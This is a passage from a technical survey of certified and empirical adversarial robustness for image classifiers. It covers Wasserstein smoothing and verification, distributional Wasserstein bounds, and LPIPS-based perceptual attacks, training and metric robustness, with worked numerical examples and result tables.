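At σ = 0.005, the median for flow noise equals the cap set by 10,000 samples, so at least half of the digits must have received a unanimous vote. More noise raises the cap but lowers the scores. The best median for flow noise is 0.0132, compared with 0.0062 for pixel noise.

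The measured advantage of flow noise is larger than √2, reaching a factor of 2.5 at σ = 0.01 and 3.2 at σ = 0.02. Levine and Feizi explain the difference by considering the total brightness of a square patch k pixels wide, which may indicate whether a stroke passes through it. Pixel noise adds k² independent random numbers to the total, so its variance is k²σ². Under flow noise, movements inside the patch cancel out and only flows across the 4k pixel borders around its edge change the total, so the variance is 4kσ². For a patch 10 pixels wide, the variances are 100σ² and 40σ².

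For patches less than four pixels wide, flow noise produces more variance than pixel noise. A single pixel has four borders, so its variance is 4σ² under flow noise and only σ² under pixel noise. The higher base accuracy with flow noise suggests that the networks relied more on larger regions than on single pixels.

On CIFAR-10, flow noise acts on each color channel separately. The best median radius was 0.000223, at σ = 0.0002, where the smoothed classifier was 77.6% accurate. That radius is about 60 times smaller than on MNIST, partly because a CIFAR-10 image divides its mass among 3,072 values. These average 0.0003 each, so even tiny flows can be large relative to them.

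A sharper formula would enlarge all of these radii without any new sampling. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) gives the tight ℓ1 bound for Laplace noise, which Teng and others had found in 2019. Applied to flows and converted to straight-line distance, it becomes

R = σ/2 · ln(1 / (2(1 − p_A))).

For σ = 0.01 and a score of 0.99, this radius is 0.0196 instead of 0.0115. The median on MNIST would rise from 0.0132 to about 0.023, and the median on CIFAR-10 to about 0.0004.

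### Certified and empirical robustness

Levine and Feizi also ran the projected Sinkhorn attack against their smoothed classifiers. On MNIST, the median radius at which the attack succeeded was about 100 times the median certified radius. The smoothed classifier was more robust to small perturbations than the adversarially trained network from 2019, but less robust to large ones.

Their test was strict in that it evaluated the classifier with all 10,000 noisy copies at every attack step and stopped at the first error, counting an abstention as an error. But the attack was weak, so the true distance to the nearest adversarial example may be much smaller than the test suggests. The improved attack by Hu and colleagues reduced the average radius needed to fool an ordinary MNIST network from 0.443 to 0.135. They did not attack the smoothed classifier, so these results don't show how much of its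 gap would disappear.

However, a better attack cannot raise the certificate. At σ = 0.01 with 10,000 samples, the published formula gives a radius of at most 0.0203, even if the classifier is stable far beyond that. A radius of 1.0, the average distance of a 5% shift on MNIST, would require σ ≈ 0.5, where the smoothed classifier was right on only 22.6% of digits. The tighter formula lowers the required σ to about 0.27, but accuracy had already fallen to 31.8% at σ = 0.2.

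### Which Wasserstein ball the certificate covers

The theorem applies to images whose pixel values sum to 1, as did the original threat model with its brightness flaw. A flow preserves this sum because whatever leaves one pixel enters another. If the classifier receives the normalized values, a dimmed copy of an image is the same input as the original. If a program instead restores the original brightness before classification, the certificate covers only images of equal total brightness.

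Either version covers the constrained ball of Hu and colleagues. The certificate also covers images with pixel values above 1, which that ball excludes. Including them keeps the certificate valid but may make its radius smaller than necessary. The certificate also lets mass move any distance across the image, whereas the attack could move it only within 5-by-5 windows.

### Deterministic verification

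The 1-Wasserstein ball consists of all images x + MF for which ‖F‖₁ ≤ ε and no pixel is negative. Linear inequalities can express both conditions, so the ball is a polytope, and an exact solver for ReLU networks could accept it as an input set.

Faster verifiers have trouble with the Wasserstein ball. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, observed that certificates based on linear-programming duality fit the ball well, because at the input they only need to maximize a linear function over it. But these certificates also need bounds on every ReLU, which verifiers usually compute by propagating intervals from the pixels. A small amount of transport can empty a single pixel into its neighbors or fill it from them, so each pixel's interval covers almost its whole range. Together, the intervals allow every pixel to change at once.

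The four-pixel row shows how loose the intervals are. At radius 0.1, each mass can change by at most 0.1. The resulting box contains the image with masses 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which is at Wasserstein distance 0.4 from the original. Suppose a network unit multiplies the four masses by 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 and adds the results. This sum can rise by 0.28 over the box, but by only 0.03 over the Wasserstein ball, when 0.1 of the mass moves from pixel 3 to pixel 2. The rise is smaller over the ball because moving mass between neighboring pixels changes the sum only by the amount moved times the difference between their weights.

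Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, used the change of coordinates to build a deterministic certificate. If the first layer computes Wx + b, they replace W with WM, so the layer takes flows as input. Each new weight is the difference between the old weights of two neighboring pixels. The result is still an ordinary neural network that any verifier for ℓ1 balls can check.

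An ℓ1 ball of flows includes some that would leave a pixel with negative mass. Wegel and colleagues can exclude these flows with linear constraints, which makes the set smaller but harder to search. In one example with a linear classifier, excluding them increased the certified radius by a factor of about 1.6. The method is complete for Wasserstein balls that measure distance in pixel steps when it is combined with a complete verifier for polytopes.

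Wegel and colleagues tested an incomplete verifier, FROWN, on a three-layer network and 100 MNIST digits. The certified radii were about four times those of a smoothed classifier with comparable accuracy, around 98%. Part of this difference may come from the units, because Wegel and colleagues measure distance in steps along the pixel grid, while the published medians for smoothing use straight-line distance. If they compared the numbers directly, converting the units would divide the ratio by up to 1.4, and using the tighter Laplace formula would divide it by another 1.7 or 1.8, leaving a ratio of about 1.6. They do not claim a general advantage, since FROWN scales badly with network depth and smoothing does not depend on depth.

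They also tried six reference images and found that a digit's certified radius varied considerably with the reference, so they propose keeping the largest radius. This variation is puzzling because, by additivity, the first layer receives x plus the perturbing flow whatever the reference, so every run checks the same network on the same set. The differences presumably come from FROWN's numerical search or from errors in computing the flows. Keeping the largest radius is sound only if every certificate is correct.

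In initial experiments, an attack using the same coordinates took about 1/160 as long as projected Sinkhorn and found adversarial examples about 1.2 times as far from the original.

For straight-line distances, a verifier could use a step from the Frank–Wolfe attack by Wu and colleagues. The largest value of a linear function c·x′ over the Wasserstein ball equals

min over λ ≥ 0 of λε + Σᵢ xᵢ · maxⱼ(cⱼ − λCᵢⱼ).

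The program needs to search over only one number, the penalty λ on distance. Every λ gives a valid upper bound, so stopping the search early may loosen the bound but won't invalidate it. In the four-pixel example, λ = 0.3 gives a bound of 0.85, which is 0.03 above the original sum of 0.82. Wu and colleagues used this idea only to attack networks, and no published Wasserstein verifier appears to have adopted it.

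### Later certificates

There has been little later work on Wasserstein balls around single inputs. In 2023, Wang and colleagues adapted Wasserstein smoothing to heart signals. A signal is a row of values, so its flows are unique and the method needs no conversion between distances. On signals that had already fooled the original classifier, Wang and colleagues report that smoothing restored some accuracy against small perturbations but helped little beyond a distance of 0.06.

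Their certified results are also weaker than they look. With σ = 0.01, they averaged the scores of 100 noisy copies and described no confidence bound. Even 100 unanimous votes would support a radius of only about 0.012 at 95% confidence under their condition. But their certified accuracy kept falling until the radius reached 0.1, so they counted some signals as certified at radii their samples cannot justify.

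*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) gives better ℓ1 certificates and computes every class score exactly, which removes the sampling error and the cap that comes with it. However, the flow argument on a grid does not carry over to this method, because the argument depends on additive noise and the method's noise is not additive. Many flows represent the same image, and additive noise gives all of them the same score. With other noise the scores can differ, so a certificate around one flow may not cover the flow that the program later assigns to a perturbed image. This problem does not arise in a single row of pixels, where each image has only one flow.

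## Wasserstein balls around the data distribution

A Wasserstein ball can also surround a whole dataset. The mass that moves is then probability instead of brightness. A test set of 10,000 images is a distribution that puts probability 1/10,000 on each image. How far probability moves from one image to another can be measured with any distance between inputs, such as the ℓ2 distance between pixel values.

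A certificate for a ball around an image x proves that the classifier gives every image in the ball the same label. A certificate for a ball around a distribution instead bounds the average loss or the accuracy for every distribution in the ball, but it does not identify any particular input as safe.

### What an average budget permits

A radius of 0.1 lets an adversary move every input by distance 0.1, only 10% of the inputs by distance 1, or 1% by distance 10.

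Suppose a classifier labels ten images correctly. The nearest misclassified input is at distance 0.2 from the first image, 0.3 from the second, 0.5 from the third and 1 from each of the other seven. If no image may move by more than 0.1, the adversary causes no errors. If only the average movement is limited to 0.1, the adversary can move the images by a total of 1, which is exactly enough to cause errors on the first three and reduce accuracy to 70%.

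The 2-Wasserstein distance limits the average squared distance, here to 0.01, which penalizes long moves more heavily. The squared distances can now total at most 0.1. Moving the first image uses 0.04, which leaves 0.06 of the 0.09 needed for the second. The adversary can move two thirds of the second image's probability, so accuracy falls to 83%. Higher orders penalize long moves even more. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) describes the limiting case, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which limits how far each input can move by the same amount and so amounts to the usual per-input threat model.

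*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* measured the difference on three ResNet-18 networks. Its attack searches for errors near each image, then uses its budget on the images that need the smallest changes to be misclassified. The table gives the lowest accuracy that any tested attack reached, with ℓ∞ as the distance between images.

| Test set and radius | No attack | Limit per input | Limit on average square | Limit on average |
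|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 65.5% | 27.7% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 52.9% | 25.3% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

No valid certificate can exceed these values. Almost nothing can therefore be certified on these networks under an average budget at the radii that are standard for per-input tests.

### A bound on the worst average loss

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) bounds the largest expected loss over all distributions P within distance ρ of the data distribution Q. In the experiments, this distance is the smallest mean squared ℓ2 movement needed to turn Q into P, so ρ = 0.01 allows a root-mean-square movement of 0.1. Labels cannot change.

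Searching over all distributions directly is hopeless, but a duality theorem reduces the search to one number, γ:

worst-case expected loss = min over γ ≥ 0 of γρ + E_Q[φ_γ(z₀)],

φ_γ(z₀) = max over z of ℓ(z) − γ‖z − z₀‖².

Here ℓ(z) is the loss at input z, and E_Q is the average over the data. A penalty of γ per unit of squared distance replaces the adversary's fixed budget, so each input becomes a separate problem. Every γ gives a valid upper bound. The penalty λ in the bound for a linear function over a single image's Wasserstein ball works the same way, with pixels in place of images.

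Suppose every data point is the number 1 and the loss is z². With ρ = 0.01 and γ = 11, the adversary's best choice is z = 1.1, so φ is 1.21 − 0.11 = 1.10. Adding γρ = 0.11 gives a bound of 1.21, which equals the loss when every point moves to 1.1. With γ = 5 the bound is 1.30, which is valid but looser. Below γ = 1 the loss grows faster than the penalty, so φ is infinite.

φ is hard to compute for a neural network. Gradient ascent may stop at a local peak and return a value that is too small, so the resulting bound may be false. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by requiring a smooth loss. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, which limits how sharply the loss can curve. If γ ≥ L, the penalty curves downward at least as strongly as the loss can curve upward, so the function to maximize is concave and gradient ascent finds its maximum.

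ReLU networks have no finite L, because the gradient jumps where a unit switches on. For example, with the loss ReLU(z), γ = 5 and a data point at −0.04, the penalized loss has zero slope at the data point, so gradient ascent does not move and returns 0. The true maximum is 0.01, at z = 0.06. A larger γ shrinks the region where this happens but never removes it. Sinha and colleagues therefore use ELUs, a smooth alternative.

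Even with ELUs, the condition limits the size of the ball. The best γ falls as ρ grows. In the example with loss z², it drops from 11 at ρ = 0.01 to 2 at ρ = 1. Once the best γ is below L, keeping γ at L preserves the guarantee, but the term γρ makes the bound looser as ρ grows. Using a smaller γ turns the search into a heuristic, like ordinary adversarial training.

The full certificate also accounts for having only n training examples. With high probability, the worst-case loss around the true distribution is at most

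γρ + (average of φ_γ over the training set) + εₙ.

The sampling term εₙ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n but grows with the complexity of the network. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical uses, and they leave it out of their plots. The term is unnecessary if the ball is centered on the test set, but the result then covers only shifts of those test examples.

The experiments used two small networks. One had hidden layers of four and two units and classified points in the plane. The other had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer and was at least 99% accurate on MNIST. With the chosen γ, the concavity condition held for 98% of the MNIST training images, so the MNIST curve is not a complete proof. The curve was nearly tight around the level of robustness reached in training. Against large perturbations, the method did worse than other kinds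 of adversarial training.

A bound on loss gives only a rough bound on accuracy. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for a wrong answer, so a worst-case average of 0.1 allows at most 14% errors. Ranking classifiers by worst-case loss can also mislead, because a narrowly correct answer has almost the same cross-entropy as a narrowly wrong one. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* proves that a classifier with perfect robust accuracy can have a higher worst-case loss than one with almost none. It also finds pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the higher loss under its attacks also has the higher accuracy.

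### Bounding accuracy with random noise

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) bounds accuracy directly, without requiring smoothness. Its robust model adds random noise to the input and classifies that single noisy copy instead of taking a vote over many. If the distribution shifts by a Wasserstein distance of at most ε, the model's accuracy changes by at most ψ(ε).

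The function ψ limits how far apart the noise distributions around two inputs can be. For two inputs at distance d, the probability of any event, including a correct answer, differs by at most ψ(d). For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ,

ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1,

where Φ(t) is the share of the standard bell curve below t.

The proof has three steps:

1. A transport plan pairs each original input with a shifted input that has the same label, at an average distance of at most ε.
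2. Within each pair, the chance of a correct answer changes by at most ψ(d).
3. Since ψ is concave, the average of ψ(d) over all pairs is at most ψ of the average distance, and therefore at most ψ(ε).

With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, accuracy can fall by at most 8.0 percentage points. If the adversary moves a tenth of the inputs by distance 1, accuracy on those inputs falls by at most 68 points, so overall accuracy falls by at most 6.8. The bound is largest when the adversary spreads the budget evenly, whereas concentrating it was the best strategy against the ten images above. The difference arises because the noise removes the sharp boundaries that made a few images easy to attack.

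The distance between two images can also be the size of the parameters of the transformation that turns one into the other, provided the transformation is additive, as brightness flows are. A color shift with parameters (1, −1, 0) doubles the red values, halves the green ones, and then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1. This change is large in pixel space, but its parameter vector has a length of only 1.41. With noise of σ = 10 on the parameters, shifting every image this way lowers accuracy by at most 5.6 percentage points. An image that no color shift of the original can produce is infinitely far from it, so the certificate does not cover a color shift combined with even slight pixel noise.

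Kumar and colleagues certified a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. For hue, they rotate all colors by a random angle drawn from the full circle. Two images that differ only in hue then have identical noise distributions, so ψ is zero and the certified accuracy is 87.9%. For color shifts, keeping one randomly chosen channel and discarding the other two gives 87.1%. Both certificates hold for shifts of any size because the noise destroys the information the shift would alter. For brightness and saturation, they use uniform noise between 0 and a, which gives ψ(ε) = ε/a up to a maximum of 1. Their proof of additivity covers only non-negative parameters.

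In *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023) found similar trends for a 20-layer ResNet on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy was often higher than an undefended network's measured accuracy under random shifts of the same size.

Certifying one model for the whole distribution took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so some samples must reuse an image with new noise. Strictly speaking, the stated confidence therefore applies only to the images in the dataset, not to all the images they represent.

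Kumar and colleagues also tested an adversary that chooses where to use its perturbation budget. For each image, it finds a small ℓ2 change that fools an undefended classifier, then attacks only the images whose change is below a threshold. This attack reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy far below the noisy classifier's certified accuracy.

The bound works in both directions, so it also limits how effectively slight alterations can make published photographs useless as training data. High accuracy on the altered images guarantees a minimum accuracy on unaltered ones. The noise needed for this guarantee substantially reduced overall accuracy.

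### Average and per-input guarantees compared

A per-input certificate can be converted into a distributional one. If the average movement is at most ε, at most a share ε/R of the inputs can move by R or more. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) has an extra term of this form in its guarantee for the paths of dynamical systems. For a classifier, the same reasoning gives

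accuracy after the shift ≥ certified accuracy at radius R − ε/R.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. With an average ℓ2 budget of 0.1, this guarantees an accuracy of at least 49% − 20% = 29%. Their 37% at radius 1 guarantees at least 27% under the same budget.

A distributional certificate cannot be converted back into certificates for individual images. A distributional certificate of 70% for the ten images would not identify which seven are safe. The model of Kumar and colleagues also draws new noise for every prediction, so it can give two different answers for the same image. Their guarantee is useful for knowing how many errors to expect after a change of camera or lighting, but it is little help to someone who must rely on one particular answer.

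Both kinds of distributional certificate described here also exclude any change in how common the classes are. They treat examples with different labels as infinitely far apart, so a dataset with 50% cats is infinitely far from one with 51%. Such changes matter in practice. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that may decline to answer, including one tested on CLINC, a collection of user requests. Out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of its evaluation data and 18.18% of the official test set. When their share rose to 30%, the precision of an unadjusted system fell to 0.753.

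Other certificates measure shifts by how much the probabilities of inputs change, ignoring the distance between inputs. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022), which Kumar and colleagues place in this group, aims to remove the smoothness assumptions that keep earlier methods from scaling to large networks. Kumar and colleagues object that such measures reach their maximum, or become infinite, when the old and new inputs do not overlap, which can happen when every image is recolored slightly.

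### Later bounds for neural networks

Chu generalizes the loss bound to losses that are neither smooth nor Lipschitz. For each distance t, Chu takes the largest rise in loss that a change of size t can cause at any data point, then draws the lowest concave curve above these values. The average loss can rise by at most the height of this curve at ε. For the ten images, counting each error as a loss of 1, the largest rise jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0.2. The curve is a straight line up to that point, with height 0.5 at ε = 0.1. The bound therefore guarantees 50% accuracy, while the true worst case is 70%, because it treats every image as if it were the most vulnerable one.

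Chu also warns against a common shortcut that multiplies the size of the gradient by ε. In the example with loss z², the shortcut gives 1.20, just below the true worst case of 1.21, so it is not an upper bound.

Computing the exact curve for a deep network is usually intractable, so Chu bounds each layer separately and combines the results. This gives tighter bounds for units whose output levels off. For example, changing a sigmoid unit's input by 4 changes its output by at most 0.76, while the Lipschitz bound allows 1. The method also covers attention layers if the quantities they multiply are bounded. But a ReLU's output can change as much as its input, so for linear and ReLU layers the method gives the same loose product of Lipschitz constants as before.

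*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) bounds the loss on new data, assuming independent training samples and a bounded input space. Its theorem implies that training typically needs a larger attack budget than the radius wanted at test time. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies transformers that learn a task from examples in their input. It places the Wasserstein ball around a distribution of tasks rather than data, and concludes that provable robustness increases with the model's capacity.

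Pallage and Lesage-Landry (2024), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shallow Convex Neural Networks*, study much simpler networks, which have a single hidden layer of ReLUs and predict numbers (such as a building's hourly energy use) instead of classes. They turn robust training with the 1-Wasserstein distance into a convex problem, so a solver can find the global optimum. They note that existing methods for deep networks don't guarantee this.

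## Balls in a learned perceptual distance: attacks and training

A Wasserstein ball measures how much brightness moves, whether or not anyone would notice the movement. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, start from human vision instead. They assume a true perceptual distance d*(x, x′), which measures how different two images look to people. Their perceptual threat model allows every image that people cannot tell apart from x:

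S(x) = {x′ : d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*}.

The threshold ε* may vary from image to image. An image of a stop sign with a sticker on it is outside this set, because people notice the sticker even though they still recognize the sign.

No program can compute d*, so Laidlaw and colleagues replace it with a distance d computed by a neural network. The resulting set, {x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε}, is their neural perceptual threat model. Their d is LPIPS, which Zhang and others introduced in 2018.

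### Computing LPIPS

LPIPS runs both images through a network trained to classify photographs and compares the network's internal activations. Each layer's activations form a grid with several numbers, called channels, at every position. The calculation has five steps:

1. Record the activations gₗ(x) of several layers l.
2. At each grid position, divide the channel values by their Euclidean length, so that they form a vector of length 1. Call the result ĝₗ(x).
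3. Divide each layer's values by √(wₗhₗ), where wₗ and hₗ are the width and height of its grid. This stops large grids from dominating.
4. Join the values from all layers into one long vector, φ(x).
5. Take the Euclidean distance, d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Suppose a layer has four positions and two channels, and the activations at one position change from (3, 4) to (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. Dividing by √4 leaves 0.14, which is the LPIPS distance if nothing else changes. If all four positions change this way, the distance is 0.28. A change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) adds nothing to the distance, because step 2 removes the overall strength of the response.

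Zhang and others also learned a weight for each channel from human judgments. Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out, so they don't need such data. They usually compute LPIPS with AlexNet, an early image classifier, using five layers whose activations are never negative. The largest possible distance is then √10 ≈ 3.2, and their usual radius is 0.5.

The network that computes the distance can be the classifier under attack or a separate one. Laidlaw and colleagues call the attack self-bounded in the first case and externally bounded in the second. A self-bounded ball has a different shape for every classifier, so two classifiers with the same accuracy at the same radius may have been tested on very different sets of images. The main evaluations therefore use AlexNet to compute the distance for every classifier.

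### Two ways to search the ball

Both attacks try to raise the score of some wrong class above the score of the correct one. The first, perceptual projected gradient descent, adapts the standard attack to the LPIPS ball. On an ℓ2 ball, the best small step follows the gradient of the loss. In LPIPS, the same pixel change can alter the activations a lot in one place and very little in another, so the best step is proportional to

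(JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and the matrix J describes how each pixel affects φ. For example, suppose two pixels affect the loss equally, but the second affects the activations ten times as strongly. An ℓ2 step changes both pixels by the same amount. The perceptual step changes the first pixel 100 times as much as the second.

This step is approximate for two reasons. J describes the network only near the current image, and the program approximates the inverse of JᵀJ with five iterations of a standard method, conjugate gradient, because exact inversion would take too much computation.

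The projection back into the ball is approximate too, because the ball isn't convex. One method repeatedly moves the image in the direction that reduces the distance fastest and stops once the image is inside the ball. Another searches along the straight line back to the original. Both return an allowed image but may miss a more damaging one. Against one perceptually trained classifier, switching from the straight-line method to the first method lowered accuracy from 45.2% to 28.7%. In self-bounded attacks, though, the straight-line method was stronger.

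The Lagrangian perceptual attack replaces the limit with a penalty. It maximizes

L(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε),

so distance costs nothing inside the ball and λ per unit outside it. If leaving the ball raises the loss by 2 per unit of distance, a penalty of 1 will not keep the search inside, but a penalty of 10 will. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten whenever the search ends outside the ball, for up to five rounds. If the last image is still outside, the attack projects it back. Its steps are approximate as well, because it estimates how far to move by testing how quickly LPIPS changes in the chosen direction.

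### What people noticed

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS matches human perception using seven types of perturbation on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Two types came from the perceptual attacks. The other five were ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes, changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores, small displacements of pixels, and recoloring. Online participants saw two images for one second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then said whether the images were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. The table shows how often participants answered "different" at three strengths of each attack.

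| Perturbation | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| ℓ2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Displacement | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recoloring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| Perceptual, projecting | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| Perceptual, Lagrangian | 14% | 27% | 45% |

For identical pairs, the figure was 4.1%. The perceptual attacks used LPIPS radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

The average LPIPS distance of an attack's images correlated strongly with how often people noticed the changes (r = 0.94). But this correlation is between per-attack averages, and a threat model has to be accurate for each image. At radius 0.5, participants noticed the Lagrangian attack three times as often as the projecting attack, although both had the same LPIPS limit. The projecting attack may stop well inside the ball, or the Lagrangian attack may find changes that are more noticeable than their LPIPS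 distance suggests.

*SCOOTER* (2025) compared 15 image metrics with human ratings of individual adversarial images. No metric reliably tracked the ratings across all six types of attack, and for some attacks the correlations were close to zero or negative.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Training against one type of change often gives little protection against others. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) scored classifiers against each attack on a scale where 100 means matching the best classifier trained against that attack. Raising the ℓ∞ training radius from 8/255 to 32/255 improved the ℓ∞ score from 82.6 to 88.1, but the average score on six other attacks fell from 42.2 to 31.8.

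Laidlaw and colleagues proposed perceptual adversarial training, which takes its attacked images from the LPIPS ball. A full Lagrangian attack at every training step would be too slow, so they use a version with a single round of ten steps, during which λ rises from 1 to 10. This version omits the final projection, so some training images lie outside the ball. The method attacks only images that the classifier already gets right, which improves accuracy on unaltered images. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10 and five days on four GPUs for ImageNet-100.

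The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100. The "all five" column counts an image only if the classifier withstands all five non-perceptual attacks at medium strength. The perceptual attacks use AlexNet and a radius of 0.5.

| Training | Unaltered | All five | Projecting | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 22.0% | 0.5% |
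| One of the five at random | 78.6% | 0.9% | 16.1% | 0.2% |
| Perceptual, self-bounded | 72.6% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 75.7% | 25.5% | 31.1% | 1.6% |

Perceptual training used none of the five attacks, yet it reached 32.5% accuracy against all of them together. To explain this, Laidlaw and colleagues measured the attacked images and found that different attacks produce very different ℓp distances but similar LPIPS distances, so one moderate LPIPS radius covers them all. This broader robustness comes with lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks alone, where the self-bounded classifier kept 45.0% and ℓ∞ training kept 55.7%.

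On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained with AlexNet's LPIPS was 27.8% accurate against four attacks together. The best method that trained on all four reached 21.4% and took about four times as long. However, the LPIPS-trained classifier was only 71.6% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 84.0% for the other. The self-bounded version was 82.4% accurate on unaltered images, but its 21.9% accuracy against the four attacks was only slightly higher than the other method's. Some of the gains also came from training on larger changes. The AlexNet version was 64.5% accurate against pixel displacements, compared with 53.9% for a classifier trained on them, but doubling the size of the displacements in training raised that classifier's accuracy to 76.1%.

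None of these classifiers is robust on the LPIPS ball itself. The Lagrangian attack reduced the best ImageNet-100 classifier's accuracy to 2.4%, so no sound certificate for that ball could cover more than 2.4% of the test images. With only the projecting attack, the same classifier's accuracy would have appeared to be 29.2%. The choice of metric matters even more. When the classifier's own activations defined the distance, no attack pushed its accuracy below 39.6%. The radius for that metric was halved to 0.25 because its distances tend to be about half as large.

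### Fooling the metric

LPIPS relies on a neural network, and neural networks have adversarial examples. An LPIPS ball can therefore exclude an image that looks the same as the original, because the computed distance is too large, and include one that is visibly different, because the distance is too small.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested the first kind of error. They used image triples in which all five human judges agreed which of two distorted images was closer to a reference. Their attack altered the closer image by at most about 4 steps out of 255 per pixel, until the metric ranked it as more distant. They checked by eye that such changes were imperceptible.

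| Distance | Agreed with people before the attack | Share of those judgments reversed |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 79.7% | 24% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% |

VGG is another image classifier, and DISTS is a network-based metric that compares structure and texture. The ℓ2 distance is less accurate than LPIPS but harder to manipulate. A small change to an image alters its ℓ2 distance from another image by at most the size of the change, whereas a network can amplify the same change many times over.

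Switching to a metric unknown to the attacker helps only partly. Ghildyal and Liu combined small displacements with pixel changes to fool the AlexNet version of LPIPS, then tested other metrics on the resulting images. These images reversed 43% of the correct judgments by the VGG version and 33% of those by DISTS.

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, searched directly for large distances. With ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.05, they pushed LPIPS above 0.5 on nearly all ImageNet-100 validation images. They call such changes nearly imperceptible, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.05 is about 13 steps out of 255, and participants in the 2020 study noticed ℓ∞ changes of 8 steps in 39% of pairs. An LPIPS distance of 0.5 also does not clearly separate visible changes from invisible ones. Their 0.5 is on a different scale from the radius of 0.5 in the 2020 study, because Ghazanfari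 and colleagues use the learned weights and add squared differences without taking a root.

A learned metric can also make the opposite error and rank visibly different images as similar. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, built a filter that gives each image the label of the most similar image in a labeled collection. With DreamSim, a metric that combines three large vision networks and is tuned to human judgments, the filter recognized 95.6% of pornographic images. After an attack with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, it recognized 5.4% and labeled 84.0% as safe. The metric had ranked these images as most similar to harmless pictures that nobody would confuse with them. The test recorded only which image was nearest, so it does not show how small the distances became.

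### Training metrics to resist attacks

Ghazanfari and colleagues propose R-LPIPS, which keeps AlexNet unchanged and relearns the channel weights on attacked images. Under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, its agreement with people was 66.3% on traditional distortions such as blur, compared with 64.2% for LPIPS. On distortions produced by neural networks, the figures were 75.2% and 70.0%. Without an attack, R-LPIPS did slightly worse than LPIPS on both kinds of distortion.

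Ghazanfari and colleagues then attacked two perceptually trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. Replacing LPIPS with R-LPIPS in the Lagrangian attack lowered accuracy from 2.1% to 0.0% on one and from 9.8% to 0.2% on the other. They take this as evidence that R-LPIPS produces stronger attacks. But each attack was limited to a distance of 0.5 in its own metric, and the same ℓ∞ changes have much smaller distances under R-LPIPS than under LPIPS, so the R-LPIPS ball of radius 0.5 may simply be larger.

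Croce and colleagues obtained much greater robustness by retraining the whole image network of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on ℓ∞ attacks. One variant trains the network to keep its output for an attacked image close to the original model's output for the unaltered image. Another trains it to match attacked images with the names of their correct classes. The cosine similarity of two images' outputs then measures how alike the images are.

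The table compares metrics on two datasets of human choices between pairs of images. In BAPPS, people judged distorted patches of photographs. In NIGHTS, they judged synthetic images that differ in properties such as pose, color and number of objects. The attack changes the reference image by up to 4/255 per pixel. The CLIP metrics were trained further on NIGHTS.

| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
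|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| CLIP | 95.4% | 0.0% | 71.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

Random guessing would give about 50%, so on BAPPS the attack still makes robust CLIP wrong more often than right. BAPPS also comes closer to testing whether someone would notice a distortion. A metric that does well on NIGHTS may rate two photographs of the same scene as similar even if anyone could tell them apart.

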